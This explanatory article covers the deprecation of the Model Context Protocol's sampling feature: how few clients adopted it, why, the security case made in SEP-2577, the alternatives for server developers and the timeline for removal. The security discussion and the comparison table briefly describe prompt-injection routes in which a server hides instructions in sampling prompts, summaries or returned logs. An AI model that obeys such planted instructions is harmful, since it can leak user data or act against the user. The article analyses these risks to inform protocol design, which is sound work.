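By May 2026, a year and a half after sampling appeared, about one MCP client in seven supported it. Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, the official list of clients (here meaning whole applications that work with MCP), had 113 entries on 25 May. All of them supported tools, but only 17 listed sampling, and two of those, mcp-agent and VT Code, supported it only in part.

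The 17 clients listed as supporting sampling included VS Code with GitHub Copilot, the open-source agent goose, the coding agent Amp, and Postman, a program for testing web interfaces. Most of the others were less widely known, and they included frameworks for building agents and a couple of phone apps. The list showed no sampling support for ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI, Claude Desktop or Claude Code. Anthropic, which had put sampling into the protocol, supported it in none of its three products on the list, and Claude Code still lacked it in October 2026.

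The list is only a rough guide. The community maintains it, and nobody had added Copilot CLI, which had gained sampling two months earlier. It also counts a hobby project the same as ChatGPT, so it can't show how many people had access to sampling. VS Code probably has more users than the other 16 clients combined.

Some developers did want sampling. When VS Code (2025) announced support in June 2025, it promoted the feature as a way for servers to use "your existing model subscription" instead of managing their own keys. A user on Cursor's forum pointed out in *MCP Sampling Support* that VS Code already had sampling and that Cursor, "for some reason", did not. A developer of ChatGPT apps also requested sampling on OpenAI's forum, in *Feature Request*, and listed many uses for it.

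### Why clients left it out

The deprecation proposal, SEP-2577, attributes the low adoption of sampling to the amount of work it requires. Van Gent writes that implementing sampling correctly requires human approval, logic for choosing a model, security measures and, since November 2025, support for tool loops.

This explanation is plausible, but mainly for developers who took the recommendations seriously. A careless developer can skip approval and pass a server's prompts straight to a model with very little code, because most of the work is in making sampling safe. A small project can skip that work more easily than a company with millions of users can, which would fit a list of clients where small projects have sampling and most big products don't. Tool loops can't explain the low adoption in the first year, because sampling didn't have them yet.

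Chafik had suggested another cause in September 2025, in the proposal that added tools to sampling. Chafik wrote that the vague `includeContext` field made sampling "particularly tricky to fully implement", and that this, together with the other precautions sampling needs, "may have contributed" to low adoption. Chafik also complained about the lack of tools, but did not give this as a reason for low adoption.

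The revision of 25 November 2025 dealt with both problems by adding tools and making context explicitly optional. Van Gent filed the deprecation proposal on 14 April 2026, less than five months later. Large vendors had little time to build and release support, so the low count in May is poor evidence that the fixes had failed.

Two more explanations fit the facts, though they are inferences that neither Van Gent nor Chafik makes. One is that low adoption among servers and low adoption among clients reinforced each other. A server that depends on sampling fails in any client without it, so its developer needs a fallback, usually an account with a model provider. Once the server has that account, it hardly needs sampling. Few servers then use the feature, so client developers have little reason to add it. Van Gent's proposal includes a count of clients but not of servers, so it can't confirm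 or rule this out.

The other reason is the cost of the completions. If users pay for the host's model by the token, a server's requests cost the host's maker nothing. If they pay a flat monthly fee, each request costs the company that sells the subscription money and brings in no extra income. This could explain why ChatGPT and the Claude apps lacked sampling.

The client list gives mixed support to the idea that cost discouraged clients from adding sampling. Some clients with sampling leave the cost to the user. MooPoint has users connect their own API keys, and oterm is built for Ollama, which runs models locally. But Copilot has sampling even though it is a subscription product. ChatWise, where users bring their own keys, and LM Studio, which runs models on the user's computer, support only tools. For those two, the work involved or a lack of demand seems a more likely reason for leaving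 out sampling than cost.

### The case for deprecation

Van Gent wrote SEP-2577 after core contributors had raised the idea at a meeting. It covers sampling and two other features: roots, which let a client tell a server which folders to work in, and logging, which lets a server send log messages to the client. The contributors had picked these three because they had the least adoption for their complexity. For sampling, Van Gent adds that servers can call a model provider directly, with full control over the model and its settings, and that removing the feature would improve security.

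Low adoption can't be the only reason sampling was deprecated. The maintainers kept elicitation, even though 16 clients on the same list support it, one fewer than sampling. Elicitation is newer, and the clients that support it include Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. It is also harder to replace, because a server can buy completions elsewhere, but only the client can ask the user a question inside the application.

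Van Gent is slightly inconsistent about how rare the deprecated features are. The case against sampling is that "few clients" support it, but Van Gent also writes that the maintainers did not turn the three features into optional extensions because "many clients and servers" already implement them. Programs must treat an extension as absent unless the other side offers it, and adding that logic to existing libraries would be complex and error-prone.

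Both descriptions could be true, since a small share of a very large number of programs is still a lot. The maintainers have no usage data to settle the question because, according to the Model Context Protocol's deprecation policy, the project has no shared telemetry. Any judgment that adoption is negligible therefore relies on what the maintainers of its libraries report.

Van Gent calls sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features because it can be used for prompt injection and data theft. Removing it would block Unit 42's hidden-story attack, but not necessarily the other two. Van Gent also writes that deprecation introduces no new security concerns. That is true of the warning labels themselves, but less clearly true of the recommended replacement, because a server that calls a provider directly has to hold an API key that could be stolen, and may send the user's data to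 a company the user doesn't know.

The guide to the official Python library gives a further reason. The "deeper problem" with sampling and roots, as the Model Context Protocol page puts it, is that the server sends a request to the client. The maintainers were rebuilding MCP so that the client starts every exchange. *MCP Is Deprecating Sampling, Roots, and Logging* (Dumbris, 2026) treats the deprecation as part of a move towards a "lean stateless tool-calling layer". But the July revision solved this problem for both sampling and elicitation by changing how their requests are delivered, so the old delivery method was a much weaker reason to drop sampling than to change it.

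Park (2026) makes a more convincing argument in *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers*, on the blog of the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP. Sampling makes it unclear whether a server only provides tools or directs the model. This can leave neither the server nor the client responsible for choosing the model, getting approval, controlling costs or blocking injections. Park attributes this argument to SEP-2577, which doesn't contain it. It is still a good argument, because most of the protections are only recommendations.

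### What developers can use instead

MCP has no new feature that replaces sampling. The official advice for existing servers is to call a model provider directly. The MCP guide for TypeScript developers says to import the provider's library into the server and call it "with your own API key". Park describes a second option: the server returns the relevant material, perhaps with a suggested prompt, and leaves the work to the host's model.

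For a tool that summarises a log file, the choices look like this:

| Method | Who pays | Who chooses the model | Who sees the log | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Whoever pays for the host's model | The client, guided by the server's preferences | The server, the host and the host's model provider | The server can hide instructions in the prompt and collect the answer |
| Server with its own provider account | The server's operator, or the user if the server asks for the user's key | The server's developer | The server and its model provider; the host and its provider get only the summary | The user can't review the prompt, a thief could take the key, and the summary can carry instructions |
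| Server returns the log to the host's model | Whoever pays for the host's model | The user or the host | The server, the host and the host's model provider | The whole log enters the main conversation, along with any instructions in it |

A provider account suits a company that runs a remote server and already pays for model access. Sampling was most useful to volunteers who give away small servers that run on users' own machines. Without it, they must either pay for their users' completions or ask each user for an API key, which someone with only a chat subscription may not have.

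Returning the log is simpler and needs no key, but it can use many more tokens. Suppose the log has 20,000 tokens and the user asks ten more questions after the summary. The host normally sends the whole conversation to the model each time, so the log adds 10 × 20,000 = 200,000 input tokens. A 500-token summary made through sampling would add 5,000. Many providers charge less for text the model has recently processed, which narrows the price difference, but the log still takes up space in the context window.

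The ChatGPT developer on OpenAI's forum thought neither alternative was ideal. Returning structured data would give up control over tone and phrasing. Calling a separate model would add cost, delay and API keys to manage, and the text might not match ChatGPT's voice.

One of the developer's examples shows the difference well. In a detective game, the server knows who committed the crime, and ChatGPT plays the suspects. If the server returns the solution as a tool result, the culprit's name enters the main conversation, where the model may reveal it much later. With sampling, the server can put the secret in a separate prompt and return only the suspect's reply. (A player who reviewed the sampling request would see the name too, so the recommended safeguard would spoil the game.)

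The developer complains about convenience and quality but doesn't rebut the security argument. The complaints do show that calling a provider directly is not an equal replacement for sampling for everyone.

### Sampling in MCP Apps

While the maintainers were preparing to deprecate sampling in the core protocol, contributors were adding it to an extension called MCP Apps, which lets a server supply an interactive page, such as a form or a chart, for the host to display in the conversation. On 6 March 2026, Chafik proposed letting these pages request completions from the host in *feat: MCP app sampling support* (ochafik, 2026).

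An earlier proposal had defined a smaller message format for this purpose, which allowed only text and images and had no tools. Chafik objected that it could not support its main intended use, "nested agents", in which an app runs its own agent and needs a tool loop. Chafik's version reused the core protocol's messages, so a host that already supported sampling could pass a page's request to its existing code. `maxTokens` remained required to limit costs. Another contributor offered to switch goose from its existing fallback to the new method.

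Chafik merged the change into the extension's code and draft specification on 21 April 2026, a week after Van Gent filed SEP-2577. Nobody mentioned the deprecation in the GitHub discussion of the change. MCP Apps therefore uses message types that Van Gent's proposal marks as deprecated. If the maintainers eventually remove those types from the libraries, the extension's developers will have to define their own or give up the feature.

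### When sampling could disappear

According to the Model Context Protocol's registry of deprecated features, the first revision that could remove sampling is the first one released on or after 28 July 2027, a year after the deprecation took effect. The core maintainers decide on removals while preparing a release, and they can leave a feature deprecated for much longer. They can also restore it if someone writes a new SEP that explains what has changed.

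The policy lets the maintainers shorten the wait before removal to as little as 90 days if a deprecated feature poses an active security risk. For sampling, that 90-day period ended on 26 October 2026. The shorter wait requires a published security advisory or documented real-world attacks, and there must be no way to reduce the risk without removing the feature. Unit 42's demonstrations don't seem to meet that standard, because they involved no known victims and a client can protect itself by reviewing requests or not declaring sampling. The earliest realistic date for removal is therefore July 2027.

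Even then, removal would apply only to the new revision. Two programs that agree to use an older revision could still exchange sampling requests if their libraries supported it. Under Van Gent's timetable, every revision that includes sampling should support it for a year after that revision's release, so a revision published in January 2027 would support it until January 2028. This timetable assumes a support policy that Van Gent left to a separate proposal, and the deprecation policy still lists the support period for old revisions as an open question.

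Large companies that implement MCP want that period limited. At a maintainers' meeting in New York in March 2026, they called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt". For now, however, old revisions are hard to avoid. On the day of the July release, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said that support for it was still "being rolled out" across the company's products. Independent libraries also follow their own schedules. The mcpkit library's *SEP-2577 Deprecations*, for example, says that sampling will keep working unchanged until version 0.4.
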